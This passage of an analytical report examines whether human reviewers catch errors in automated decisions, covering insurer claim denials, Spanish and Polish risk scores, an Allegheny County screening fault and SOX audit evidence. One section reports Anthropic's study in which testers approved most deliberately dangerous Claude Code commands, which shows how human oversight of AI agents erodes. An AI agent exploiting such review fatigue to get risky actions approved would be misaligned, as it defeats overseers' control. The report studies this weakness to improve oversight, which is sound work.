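These accuracy figures set limits on d and f. With the birds, the error rate fell from 27% to 10%, so people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, and more if they made any of its right answers wrong. With the hotel reviews, the error rate rose from 27% to 31%, so people must have overturned at least 5% of the AI's right answers. One possible explanation, proposed in the meta-analysis, is that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. People who can barely tell a fake review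 from a real one have little basis for deciding when the AI is wrong.

Human review can work very well. In the bird experiment, it removed more than half of the AI's errors. But this required reviewers who were better than the AI to begin with, and organisations often adopt a model because they hope it will do better than their staff.

The evidence on newer systems is broadly similar. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that in the 2024 meta-analysis, studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall loss or gain relative to the better partner, which might have meant that people were learning to work with AI. An update by the meta-analysis team makes that less likely. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) examined 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but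 0.35 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

The second figure is less certain than the first, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons tested the AI alone. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The update includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of the models it covers are probably well behind those of late 2026.

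It also found that people improved more over their unaided performance when the AI gave explanations. This seems to contradict the MIT Solve experiment, but both results could be true. If the AI is better than the person, an explanation that persuades the person to follow the AI will raise their score whether or not they check anything, so the higher score would not be evidence of oversight.

As models improve, more reviewers will be in the position of the people judging hotel reviews. On GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, human experts get about 65% right, while the leading model of 2026 gets about 94%, according to the World Economic Forum article. An expert who reviewed that model's answers and insisted on their own whenever the two differed would raise the error rate from 6% to 35%. The article adds that reviewers may lose their skill as the model takes over the work that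 kept them in practice, which would lower d and raise f over time. A better model can also make people less attentive, a lesson HBS AI Institute draws from *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's field experiment with recruiters. The institute warns that the combined performance of people and AI may not improve as fast as the AI.

A reviewer who is less accurate than the model overall can still be useful. The radiologists did better when they had information that the AI lacked, and a loan officer might likewise see that an applicant has paid off her car loan when the model has no record of it. Such an officer could have a high d for errors of that kind and keep f low by leaving the model's other decisions alone. But the officer would have to avoid overriding the model on a hunch, which the bankers and recruiters in the European experiment apparently could not do.

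## What sign-off records show in deployed systems

A log of approvals rarely shows what the reviewers did, so outsiders usually need a second source. A few deployed systems have one: an internal scorecard at a health insurer, an employee's sworn testimony at a mortgage company, and a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that showed wrong scores to child-welfare workers. Most of the cases are discouraging, but the Allegheny workers did rather well.

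### Signing faster than anyone can read

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, checks some claims with a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The system compares each test or treatment with a list of the illnesses for which Cigna accepts it. If the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes to a Cigna doctor, called a medical director, to sign the denial. Many states require a doctor's review before an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds.

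In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The report drew on internal documents and interviews with former employees, who said the doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patient records. One former Cigna doctor said 50 denials took about ten seconds.

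The average is too low for the doctors to have reviewed many claims carefully. Even if they had spent no time on the other claims, they could have given five minutes to only one claim in 250.

Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure, but the number of denials is damning without it. According to the scorecard, one medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she had spent 40 eight-hour days on nothing else, she would have had 9.5 seconds per claim, too little to open a medical file and form a view of it.

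A bank could run the same check on its loan officers, using only its sign-off log and their working hours. It should compare total hours with total cases, because an officer who reads ten files and then signs all ten together will appear to have spent a second on each. The check can show that an officer had too little time to read the files, since ten seconds is not enough for a loan file, but it cannot show that an officer who had a file open for ten minutes read it.

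Cigna argues that its doctors didn't need the patient's file. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit by customers, the company's lawyers say the doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, Cigna's coverage policy and other basic information. They say the doctors could work quickly because the policies already reflected the medical evidence. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

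This has some merit, since comparing two codes takes much less time than reading a medical history. But a doctor who only confirms that the codes don't match is repeating what the software has done, and will miss any patient whose case the list did not anticipate. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found that the test had been necessary.

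The speed of the reviews is strong evidence that Cigna's doctors did not study individual cases, but it is little help in estimating how many denials were wrong. The former executive who built the system told ProPublica that it found claims Cigna had a right to deny. Patients rarely appealed, and Cigna expected only 5% to do so. A congressional committee that asked Cigna for documents about PxDx noted that about 80% of appealed denials in Cigna's private Medicare plans were overturned, ProPublica reported. Those denials were refusals to approve care in advance, and people with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so the 80% figure can't be applied to PxDx.

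In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed half of the original plaintiffs and the customers' main claim, which was for unpaid benefits. The judge let some of the remaining plaintiffs pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows both sides still questioning witnesses in August 2026, after Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. They proposed to argue until March 2027 about whether the case can proceed as a class action. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

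Employees can sign documents without reading them even when no software recommends a decision. In many US states, a lender that wants to foreclose on a home through the courts files a sworn statement by someone who claims personal knowledge of the loan. Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of the mortgage company GMAC, testified in lawsuits that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month and lacked the personal knowledge he claimed in his sworn statements. His testimony helped set off the "robo-signing" scandal of 2010. In 2012, five large mortgage companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over this and other abuses.

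Stephan's 10,000 documents a month work out to about a minute each, which is long enough to check a name and a balance. The volume alone is therefore weaker evidence than it is at Cigna, but Stephan himself testified that he did not check the documents. Many of the homeowners were probably behind on their payments, and for them an honest affidavit would have led to the same foreclosure.

### Officers who rarely change the score

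Spanish police use a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, the software assigns a risk level, and that level determines how much protection she gets. Police made more than 7.1 million of these assessments between 2007 and January 2025, according to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the current protocol. An officer may raise the risk level but not lower it.

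Officials told The New York Times for *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) that police accept the software's result about 95% of the time. The number may be old, since AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces the same 95% to a 2014 study.

Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) concludes from the 95% figure that officers are handing their judgement over to the system. This goes further than the figure allows. Agreeing with a good model is not a fault, and the officer who reviews the score also supplied the answers behind it, so the level may already reflect most of what the officer knows. An officer who fears for a woman's safety can also answer doubtful questions in a way that raises the level, without overriding anything. And because the rule allows officers only to raise the level,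 those who thought it too high had to leave it alone.

Eticas also cites research suggesting that officers question the system less when their workload rises. That would be more worrying than the 95%, since a heavier workload does not make the software more accurate. But Eticas could not test this because it had no access to VioGén's data. It had offered the interior ministry a free, confidential audit from the inside, which never took place.

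The New York Times found that in a judicial review of 98 killings, VioGén had put 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. An officer's decision to raise the level might have mattered most in these cases, but they don't show whether the officers had any reason to raise it. If most of the women police assess have low scores, most of the deaths could fall in that group even when the scores are informative. A fairer test of the officers would compare how often they raised the level for women whose partners later attacked them with how often they raised it for everyone else.

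In January 2025, the Spanish government announced a major overhaul of VioGén after questions about its effectiveness, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The new protocol abolished the "no appreciable risk" level, partly because some women at that level later suffered serious attacks. Spain's official *Datos estadísticos* (2026) show the system in use in May 2026 with four risk levels, from low to extreme.

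Poland had an even lower override rate. From 2014, its job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could move someone to another group, but did so in fewer than one case in 100. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group that studied the system, linked this partly to lack of time and fear of supervisors. Those reasons are stronger evidence than the low rate that the review was a formality, because neither depends on whether the score was right. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis of the profiling in 2018, and the government abandoned it the following year.

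Catalonia's prisons have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009, and two audits of it appeared in 2024. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* reverse-engineered the tool from outside. Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024) used official data and, according to Euronews (2024), found no serious bias by age, gender or nationality. It did find that the tool failed to recognise that inmates under 30 who had been violent in prison were likely to reoffend. A useful next step in testing the staff would be to check whether they questioned these inmates' scores, as they ought to have. Martínez Cristóbal argues that both VioGén and RisCanvi have led professionals to disregard their own judgement, but this is hard to establish without such a check.

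### Approving an AI agent's commands

Programmers who use AI agents can face more approval requests in a day than a VioGén officer sees in weeks. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Until recently, it asked permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

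Most of the commands were presumably harmless, so a careful user would also have approved nearly all of them. Users' responses to plans are more revealing. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work, so they evidently don't approve everything they see. But it is easier to have an opinion about a plan than about a line of code, and users may reject a plan because they want something different, not because they found a mistake.

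Anthropic then tested whether people refuse dangerous requests, which an approval rate doesn't measure. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six that the checker let through.

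Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This is some of the most direct evidence that repeated approval wears reviewers down, but it is not quite conclusive, since the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

The testers were working on a study task in a test environment and might have taken more care with their own code. Anthropic also had its automated checker to promote. The experiment measured only the detection rate, not false overrides. But 13.6% is so low, for commands chosen to be obviously dangerous, that these weaknesses would have to be severe to change the conclusion that manual review worked poorly.

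Many users had already stopped reviewing. By June 2026 almost half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that approved some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated checker the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

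### The fault in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. The workers who take the calls decide which reports to "screen in", or send for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that draws on public records about the family. It gives a score from 1 to 20 for how likely it is that the authorities will remove a child from the home or that someone will report the family again. If the risk of removal scores 18 or more, the screen labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker who wants to drop it needs a supervisor's approval.

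For a time, some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so a family with a long history in the records could appear to have almost none. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were badly off, and the workers had no warning about which ones.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, treated the accident as a natural experiment. County staff could never have run it on purpose, because that would have meant deliberately misleading people about children in danger. The researchers recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score on the screen and the worker's decision. They had data on 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, a period that includes 19 months before the tool arrived, after excluding calls in which workers had no choice or saw no score.

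The workers did use the tool. They screened in about 45% of calls both before and after it arrived, but the kinds of calls they screened in changed. Among calls with a correct removal score of 18 or more, the share screened in rose from 58% to 71%. Yet the workers' decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the scores they were shown, most clearly for calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15.

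| Displayed score of 11–15 | Screened in | Of those investigated, share in which the county opened a case |
|---|---|---|
| Lower than it should have been | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

Workers were about twice as likely to send families for investigation when the tool had understated their risk, although a worker who relied only on the screen would have treated both groups alike. The social workers who visited the families with understated risk also found reason to open a case far more often. Even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low, workers screened in high-risk calls about as often as when the tool had labelled them mandatory.

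The workers were less good at recognising false alarms. They dropped 43% of the calls that the tool had labelled mandatory by mistake, modestly more than the 34% they dropped of all calls labelled mandatory. If every dropped call with a correct label counted as an error, the workers would have made more errors than they corrected unless at least about 40% of the labels were mistaken.

That standard would be unfair, however, because even a correctly calculated score is only a prediction from old records. The worker has heard the call, may know that someone investigated the family last month, and works for an agency that can't investigate everyone. Dropping a high-scoring case could well be the right decision.

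The study does not show how often workers were right to drop a call, because nobody investigated the dropped calls. Among the calls they sent on, the share in which the county opened a new case rose from 18% before the tool to 21% afterwards, and the share it linked to an existing case rose from 19% to 23%. This suggests that workers with the tool chose better than workers without it, but it does not show that they chose better than the tool would have alone, which is the comparison that mattered in the laboratory.

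The workers did not need to notice that the tool was broken, because the correct information was still in the records and they only had to look at it. The county has since fixed the fault, and De-Arteaga and colleagues commend it for making the problem public, which they say organisations seldom do.

### What the Allegheny workers had

De-Arteaga and colleagues think several working conditions helped, though a single county's records can't separate them. The other cases offer a rough comparison.

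| Reviewers | Time | Information besides the recommendation | Power to depart from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny call workers | Enough to look through the records | The call and the county's own records | Yes, with a supervisor's approval for "mandatory" cases |
| Cigna medical directors | Under ten seconds per claim for the busiest | No patient file, according to former staff; codes and coverage policy, according to Cigna | Yes on paper, but Cigna tracked how fast they cleared cases |
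| VioGén officers | Up to 72 hours to settle the first assessment | The woman's account, witnesses and documents, much of it already in the score | Upwards only |
| Claude Code users | Their own choice, with dozens or hundreds of requests a day | The command and their own project | Complete |

The authority to refuse does not seem to be enough for effective oversight. Claude Code users could refuse any command, but the testers still approved most of the dangerous ones. The Allegheny workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop a "mandatory" case, yet they dropped a third of these cases. Requiring approval probably discourages some good overrides, but it did not stop these workers from disagreeing with the tool.

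Information from a separate source looks more important. The Allegheny score came from databases, while the worker had also listened to someone describe what was happening to the child. When the databases fed the tool zeros, this didn't affect what the worker knew. A VioGén officer may have just as much information and more time, but the score depends on the same officer's answers, so a mistake in them is likely to affect both the score and the officer's judgment. According to the former employees, Cigna's doctors had no information that the software lacked. A loan officer who can open the applicant's bank statements is more like the Allegheny worker, provided the model didn't use the same statements and the officer has time to read them.

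The tool also gave the Allegheny workers a score with no reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues are unsure whether this helped. A list of the inputs might have exposed the false zeros or led workers to believe they needn't check the records.

The workers also had the advantage of learning to judge calls before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the raw records without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. A bank that recruits its loan officers after installing the model would have to teach them to assess applicants without it.

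## Whether independent testing of controls improved financial reporting

Outsiders learned from internal documents and former employees how Cigna's doctors signed denials. They learned how well Allegheny County's call workers judged their cases because some software broke. Section 404(b) relies less on luck because it requires an outside auditor to test a larger company's accounting controls every year, whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

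Independent testing of controls began in 2004 and seems to have improved controls and accounts in its first few years. Most studies of later years find little or no benefit, but they mostly cover small companies, and some could easily have missed a modest effect.

### What the raw figures hide

The SEC groups companies mainly by public float, the value of their shares in public hands. Large accelerated filers have a float of at least $700 million, and accelerated filers have at least $75 million. "Accelerated" refers to their earlier deadlines for filing reports. The rest are non-accelerated filers, which are exempt from needing an auditor's opinion on their controls. According to the SEC's 2026 proposal to widen this exemption, management in recent years has reported ineffective controls at about 42% of non-accelerated filers, 16% of accelerated filers and 5% of large accelerated filers.

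The auditors may not be the reason for the difference, because the smaller companies also tend to be younger and poorer. Older figures in the SEC's *Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (2020) give another reason for caution.

| | Non-accelerated | Accelerated | Large accelerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management reported ineffective controls (yearly average, 2014–18) | 40.0% | 8.9% | 4.1% |
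| Of companies with ineffective controls in 2018, share that had reported them four years running | 39.9% | 11.3% | 7.2% |
| Accounts later restated for a material error (yearly average, 2014–17) | 2.9% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Non-accelerated filers reported ineffective controls more than four times as often as accelerated filers, yet the two groups restated their accounts for material errors equally often. These restatement rates exclude emerging growth companies, which are also exempt from independent testing and had a rate of 3.9%. In the SEC's newer figures, non-accelerated filers restate only slightly more often than accelerated filers.

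Weak controls may do little harm at a company with simple accounts, or the exempt companies may have errors that nobody has found. A company restates its accounts only after someone notices a mistake, and an auditor who tests controls may find some that would otherwise have gone uncorrected. Outside testing could therefore make accounts more accurate and still raise the restatement rate, at least for a while.

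The rates of ineffective controls are hard to interpret too. A company that repairs a weakness before the end of its financial year can report effective controls, so the report may not show that the auditor found anything. Management also learns of the auditor's findings before it signs. In the data behind its 2026 figures, the SEC noted only two cases in which management and the auditor disagreed.

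The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, compared restatements from 2005 to 2011 in *Internal Controls* (2013). Exempt companies made up 60% of all companies and almost 64% of those that restated, a small difference. GAO also cited an analysis by the research firm Audit Analytics, limited to companies that had called their controls effective. Those without an auditor's opinion restated 46% more often than those with one. This is a better comparison because both groups had made the same claim, but it still compares small companies with large ones.

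Some exempt companies pay for an auditor's opinion on their controls anyway, and GAO cited a study that found they had fewer restatements. They are a poor guide to how testing would affect other exempt companies, because they made up only 6.9% of the exempt group even at the peak in 2009, and companies with something to hide are unlikely to volunteer.

### Companies near the $75 million line

In 2004, Section 404 began to apply to companies with a public float of at least $75 million, but not to smaller ones. *The effect of SOX section 404* (Iliev 2010) estimates the law's effects by comparing companies just above and below this threshold, which had much in common. Companies that had to comply reported more conservative earnings, meaning roughly that they claimed less profit where the accounting rules left them a choice. Compliance also reduced the market value of small companies on balance.

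Conservative earnings are probably an improvement if managers had been exaggerating profits, as they had at Enron and WorldCom. But conservative earnings can still be inaccurate, since a company can also misstate its accounts by reporting too little profit.

Iliev's result also does not isolate the effect of the auditor. American companies below the threshold could put off the outside test, and they could also put off their own assessment under 404(a) until the end of 2007. Near the threshold, he was therefore mainly comparing companies that had to follow all of Section 404 with companies that did not yet have to follow any of it.

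Companies could also influence which side of the threshold they were on. In its 2020 rule, the SEC cited research finding that companies near the threshold were more likely to release bad news in the quarter when the SEC measures float, pay out more to shareholders, cut investment, and leave more shares with insiders. The comparison would make the law look more effective than it was if the companies that stayed small this way were hiding bad accounts, and less effective if they were well-run companies with little use for an auditor's opinion. The SEC knew of no direct evidence that companies were avoiding scrutiny, and researchers disagree about how common the practice was after 2009.

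Jennifer McCallen and three colleagues used the same threshold over a longer period and summarised their results on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They studied companies with floats between $25 million and $125 million from 2004 to 2015. A company's float doesn't always determine whether its controls are audited, so they used the threshold to predict which companies would have an audit and estimated the audit's effect from that prediction.

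They found no evidence that the audit made accounts more reliable, whether measured by restatements or by unusual patterns in reported profit. They also found no evidence that self-reported weaknesses were worse at predicting later restatements when no auditor had tested the controls, even though management might disclose small problems and keep quiet about large ones.

The post also cites a 2019 study by Bhaskar, Schroeder and Shepardson, which found lower reporting quality at companies that had their controls audited. Poor testing of controls could explain this. Auditors who believe that a company's controls work can check fewer of its transactions, so if they tested the controls badly, they could check too few and do a worse audit of the financial statements.

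All this evidence comes from companies near $75 million. A company with 50 subsidiaries has many more places where a control can fail without the chief executive noticing, so an outside test might do more good there. Researchers can't easily find out, because the law has required the test at every established company of that size.

### Outside audits compared with self-assessment

Accurate annual accounts don't prove that a company's controls work, because the auditor may have corrected errors before publication. *Do SOX 404 Control Audits and Management Assessments Improve Overall Internal Control System Quality?* (Schroeder and Shepardson, 2016) avoids this problem by using quarterly accounts, which companies publish without a full audit.

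Researchers examined accruals, the part of profit that depends on timing and estimates instead of cash received or paid. For example, a company that sells on credit must estimate how many customers will never pay. If it assumes 2% and 5% don't pay, it will report profit that never turns into cash. Good controls should make such mismatches smaller, including in quarters when no auditor is checking the figures.

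Schroeder and Shepardson found that outside audits of controls brought benefits at first, but after 2007 control quality deteriorated at companies with these audits relative to those without them. They found only limited evidence that management's assessments made any difference.

In 2007, the PCAOB replaced its first standard for these audits with a less demanding one. The new standard told auditors to concentrate on the riskiest areas and let them rely more on other people's work. The PCAOB meant to remove unnecessary procedures, but the results suggest that auditors may also have dropped some useful ones.

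A rival explanation is that small companies had to start assessing their own controls in the same year. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* (2017) compared companies worth less than $150 million. Material misstatements became less likely at the exempt companies after they began their self-assessments, and the improvement was significantly larger than at the companies that already had audits. The paper presents this as support for self-assessment as a cheaper alternative to the outside test.

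Both studies find that the gap between audited and unaudited companies moved in the same direction after 2007. They disagree about whether the audited companies were getting worse or the unaudited ones were improving, though both could be true. Even if self-assessment did help the exempt companies, that would not show that it works as well as an audit. The audited companies had been assessing and testing their controls for three years by then, and may already have made the easy repairs.

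### What happened when inspectors pressed the auditors

Between 2005 and 2009, auditors found fewer and fewer companies with ineffective controls, but this may not mean that controls were improving. Auditors were also giving clean opinions to more companies whose accounts contained material errors, and the SEC suspected that they were missing weaknesses. In 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to look harder at whether auditors had enough evidence for their opinions on controls.

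DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, compared audit firms with one another and over time. They controlled for lasting differences between firms and for anything that affected all firms in a given year. When PCAOB inspectors found more deficiencies in a firm's control audits, the firm later issued more adverse opinions, which declare a client's controls ineffective.

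An auditor can issue more adverse opinions just by becoming more suspicious of every client, as a loan officer can raise the number of overrides by reversing refusals at random. DeFond and Lennox therefore looked at clients whose accounts contained misstatements at the time, and so deserved an adverse opinion. Auditors issued more adverse opinions to these clients too, so their detection rate, in the sense used for loan officers, seems to have risen. Audit fees also rose, as one would expect if auditors were doing more work.

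The national figures fit this account. Adverse opinions rose from 3.4% of all opinions on controls in 2010 to 6.0% in 2014, according to the PCAOB's *Update on Trends and Issues in Audits of Internal Control*. The PCAOB had an interest in a trend that reflected well on its inspections, but DeFond and Lennox had no PCAOB funding. They also expected some resistance from auditors, who had complained that inspectors were second-guessing their judgement and who risked losing clients by issuing adverse opinions.

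Their study is good evidence that auditors test controls more carefully when their own work is inspected. It is weaker evidence that investors got better accounts, because the main outcome it measured was the auditor's opinion, and an opinion issued at the same time as a restatement does little to prevent the error. In 2020 the SEC noted that auditors tended to identify control weaknesses at about the same time as companies restated their accounts, and that inspections had made early warnings only slightly more common.

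Inspection may also improve only the work that inspectors see. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?*, studied the checks that large audit firms run on their own partners. Partners could predict when the firm would inspect them and which audit it would choose, and their teams concentrated on that audit. The partners' other clients presumably got less attention.

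### What managers and investors thought of it

The people who produce and use companies' accounts might have noticed if the outside test made those accounts more reliable. The SEC surveyed financial executives in December 2008 and January 2009. A 2013 analysis of the results by Cindy Alexander and colleagues found that the cost of complying with 404(b) fell steadily as companies gained experience, and that executives' view of its net benefit eventually improved. According to the SEC, fewer people answered the question about net benefits than the other questions.

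Executives at smaller companies viewed Section 404 less favorably. Among accelerated filers with revenue below $100 million, 30% said that its costs far outweighed its benefits, compared with 14% at accelerated filers with higher revenue. These answers are useful evidence of the burden, but executives are not the best judges of whether the test protects investors, since any who had been exaggerating profits would find it particularly burdensome.

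Share prices reflect investors' opinions of a company. In a 2009 study, Hollis Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues looked at companies that had reported control weaknesses and later received a clean opinion from their auditor. Around the time of the clean opinion, the cost of equity, the return investors require for holding a company's shares, fell by an average of 1.51 percentage points. With a drop that large, investors who had wanted 10% a year would accept about 8.5%.

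Investors had some reason to care. *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies and Their Remediation* (Ashbaugh Skaife, Collins and colleagues, 2006) found that companies with reported weaknesses had less reliable accruals. But the 2009 result can't separate the value of the audit from the value of the repair. The companies had fixed their controls and the auditor had confirmed it, and investors might have reacted much the same way to a repair they could verify by other means. A company that fixes its accounting may also be improving in other ways.

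*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that small companies exempt from independent testing of their controls saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. It compares this saving with $719 million in lower operating performance at companies that failed to repair their controls, and a $935 million fall in market value that was delayed because companies had not disclosed their weaknesses.

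These numbers make the exemption look like a bad bargain, but they can't sensibly be added together because they measure different kinds of loss. The $719 million is a loss to the companies if the unrepaired controls caused their poor performance, but bad management may have caused both. The $935 million is partly a transfer, since shareholders who sold before the bad news came out gained at the expense of those who bought. Both figures concern profits and share prices, so they are only indirect evidence about whether accounts became more accurate.

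Other studies of share prices conflict. The SEC's 2020 review cites one that found the outside test lowered the value of foreign companies, and another that found it raised the value of smaller ones. Investors were reacting to the test's expected cost as well as its expected benefit, so a fall in price doesn't mean they thought the test was useless.

### The 2020 exemption

In 2020 the SEC exempted most companies with annual revenue below $100 million from having an outside auditor test their controls, including many whose controls had been tested this way for years. Researchers, who had usually studied the effect of adding the auditor's opinion on controls, could now study the effect of removing it.

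The SEC had itself forecast that, over time, an additional 15% of the newly exempt companies would fail to maintain effective controls. It expected the share of companies restating their accounts to rise by two percentage points, and the share restating for a material error to rise by half a point. It estimated the typical correction at about $1.5 million of profit for each year restated. Spread across all the exempt companies, the half-point increase comes to $7,500 per company per year, which is small compared with the savings the SEC expected. This average is reasonable for weighing a rule, but it understates the harm to shareholders of the companies that restate.

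*Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers* (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2024), by the same team that had studied the $75 million threshold, compared companies below the revenue limit with companies just above it, before and after the change. If the pandemic had made reporting worse in both groups, for example, the comparison would account for that, provided that the effect was about equal.

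There was no evidence that financial reporting got worse at companies exempt from the outside test. They did not report more material weaknesses, have more misstatements or show more abnormal accruals than companies that were not exempt. Few of the exempt companies chose to keep paying for the test.

This is the most direct evidence on removing the test, and it weighs against the view that every public company needs one. But it is limited because management can report only the weaknesses that someone finds. If controls got worse after 2020 and companies also found a smaller share of their weaknesses, the number reported could stay the same. Misstatements can go undetected too. Abnormal accruals don't depend on anyone detecting an error, but they are only a rough sign of one, since an honest company can have an unusual year.

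The exempt companies were also unusual. The SEC expected the typical one to have about 85 employees and most to be losing money. Many were developing drugs. Most banks below the revenue limit still had to have a similar audit under separate banking rules.

### Why the studies disagree

*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed the first decade of research and concluded that financial reporting seemed to have improved after the Act, but that the evidence on what caused the improvement was weak. The Act also required executives to certify their accounts, put independent directors in charge of hiring auditors, and created a regulator to inspect the auditors' work. A before-and-after comparison therefore can't separate the effect of Section 404 from the effects of these other changes.

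The studies that do better than this can be reconciled in several ways.

Companies may have made lasting repairs in the first few years. Suppose a company's first control audit finds that the clerk who enters invoices can also release payments. The company separates the two jobs and has no reason to combine them again when the SEC exempts it 15 years later. Studies would then find a benefit in the early years but no harm from the exemption. Lasting repairs can't fully explain the results, though, because Schroeder and Shepardson found the audited companies losing ground after 2007, while the audits were still going on. At least some of the early gains seem to have depended on demanding tests.

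Ordinary audits have also changed. Every public company must have its accounts audited, even if it is exempt from the test of its controls. Since 2010, stricter PCAOB standards have required the auditor in an ordinary audit to evaluate the design of certain controls and check that the company has put them in place. An audit under 404(b) also requires the auditor to give an opinion on whether the controls work, but the two kinds of audit differ less than they did in 2004. This is probably the best explanation for the weak results after 2010, since the exempt companies still had an outsider looking at their controls, though less closely.

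Low-revenue companies may have had less to gain from independent testing of their controls. A common way to inflate profit is to record sales too early, which a company with no sales can't do. The SEC found that, among accelerated filers between 2014 and 2018, 1.3% of those with revenue below $100 million restated their accounts in a given year because of errors in recording revenue, compared with 3.3% of those with higher revenue. The two groups had similar restatement rates for errors involving complicated debt and share arrangements, at 0.7% and 0.6% respectively.

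Finally, some of the studies may have been too small to detect the effect they were meant to measure. Suppose researchers follow 300 exempt companies and 300 similar ones for three years, or 900 annual reports in each group. If 3% of the reports contain an error that leads to a material restatement, each group will have about 27 of them. If exemption raises that rate by half a percentage point, as the SEC forecast, the exempt group will have four or five more. Chance alone would produce a gap of five or more about half the time.

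The researchers would need nearly 20,000 reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in restatements from 3% to 3.5%. Only about 6,000 companies a year file annual reports on the SEC's domestic forms, so the two groups together would require more than six years of reports from all of them. A finding of no significant change in restatements is therefore compatible both with the harm the SEC predicted and with no harm.

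The same explanation doesn't work for the forecast about controls. If an additional 15% of 300 companies, or 45, had developed ineffective controls and reported them, researchers would almost certainly have noticed. Either the SEC was too pessimistic, the decline takes longer than a few years, or the companies are not reporting it.

The case for outside testing of controls is fairly good where nobody has tested them before and where the testers face inspection themselves. It is weak for small companies with simple accounts that already have an ordinary audit. There is little direct evidence either way for the largest companies, which hold most investors' money.

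### Testing the people who review AI

Human review of AI decisions resembles accounting controls in 2004 more than those in 2020. The companies that the SEC exempted in 2020 still had audited accounts, and many had been through years of control audits. A bank whose loan officers sign off on a model's refusals may never have had an outsider check either the reviews or the refusals, and laws on human review seldom require such a check. The early studies, which found gains, are therefore the better guide to what a first independent test of human review might achieve, though quarterly accruals are very different from loan refusals.

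An outside assessor could also measure the effect of loan review much more easily than researchers could measure the effect of Section 404. The researchers had to wait for restatements, which are rare, late and incomplete. The assessor could give the officers cases with known answers. With 300 wrong refusals, the assessor could measure the officers' detection rate to within about 6 percentage points, and with correct refusals, the rate at which they override them by mistake.

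If a second team at the bank catches the officers' mistakes before the letters go out, the final refusals may be accurate even though the first review is worthless. The assessor should therefore judge the officers' decisions before anyone else corrects them. Schroeder and Shepardson used quarterly accounts for the same reason.

A bad outside test might be worse than none, because a bank with a clean report from an assessor may cut back on its own checks, much as an auditor who trusts a company's controls may examine fewer transactions. Auditors gave undeserved clean opinions between 2005 and 2009, which suggests that this danger is real. A regulator that required outside tests of AI review would need to re-test an unpredictable sample of the assessors' work.

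Introducing the requirement in stages would also help. Much of what researchers know about Section 404 comes from thresholds and delays that Congress and the SEC adopted to spare small companies the expense. A regulator could start with banks above a certain size and, before the first test, measure detection and false override rates at banks both above and below that size. It would then have a direct count of errors from before the testing began, which the SEC has never had.

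## Whether signed reports disclose failures

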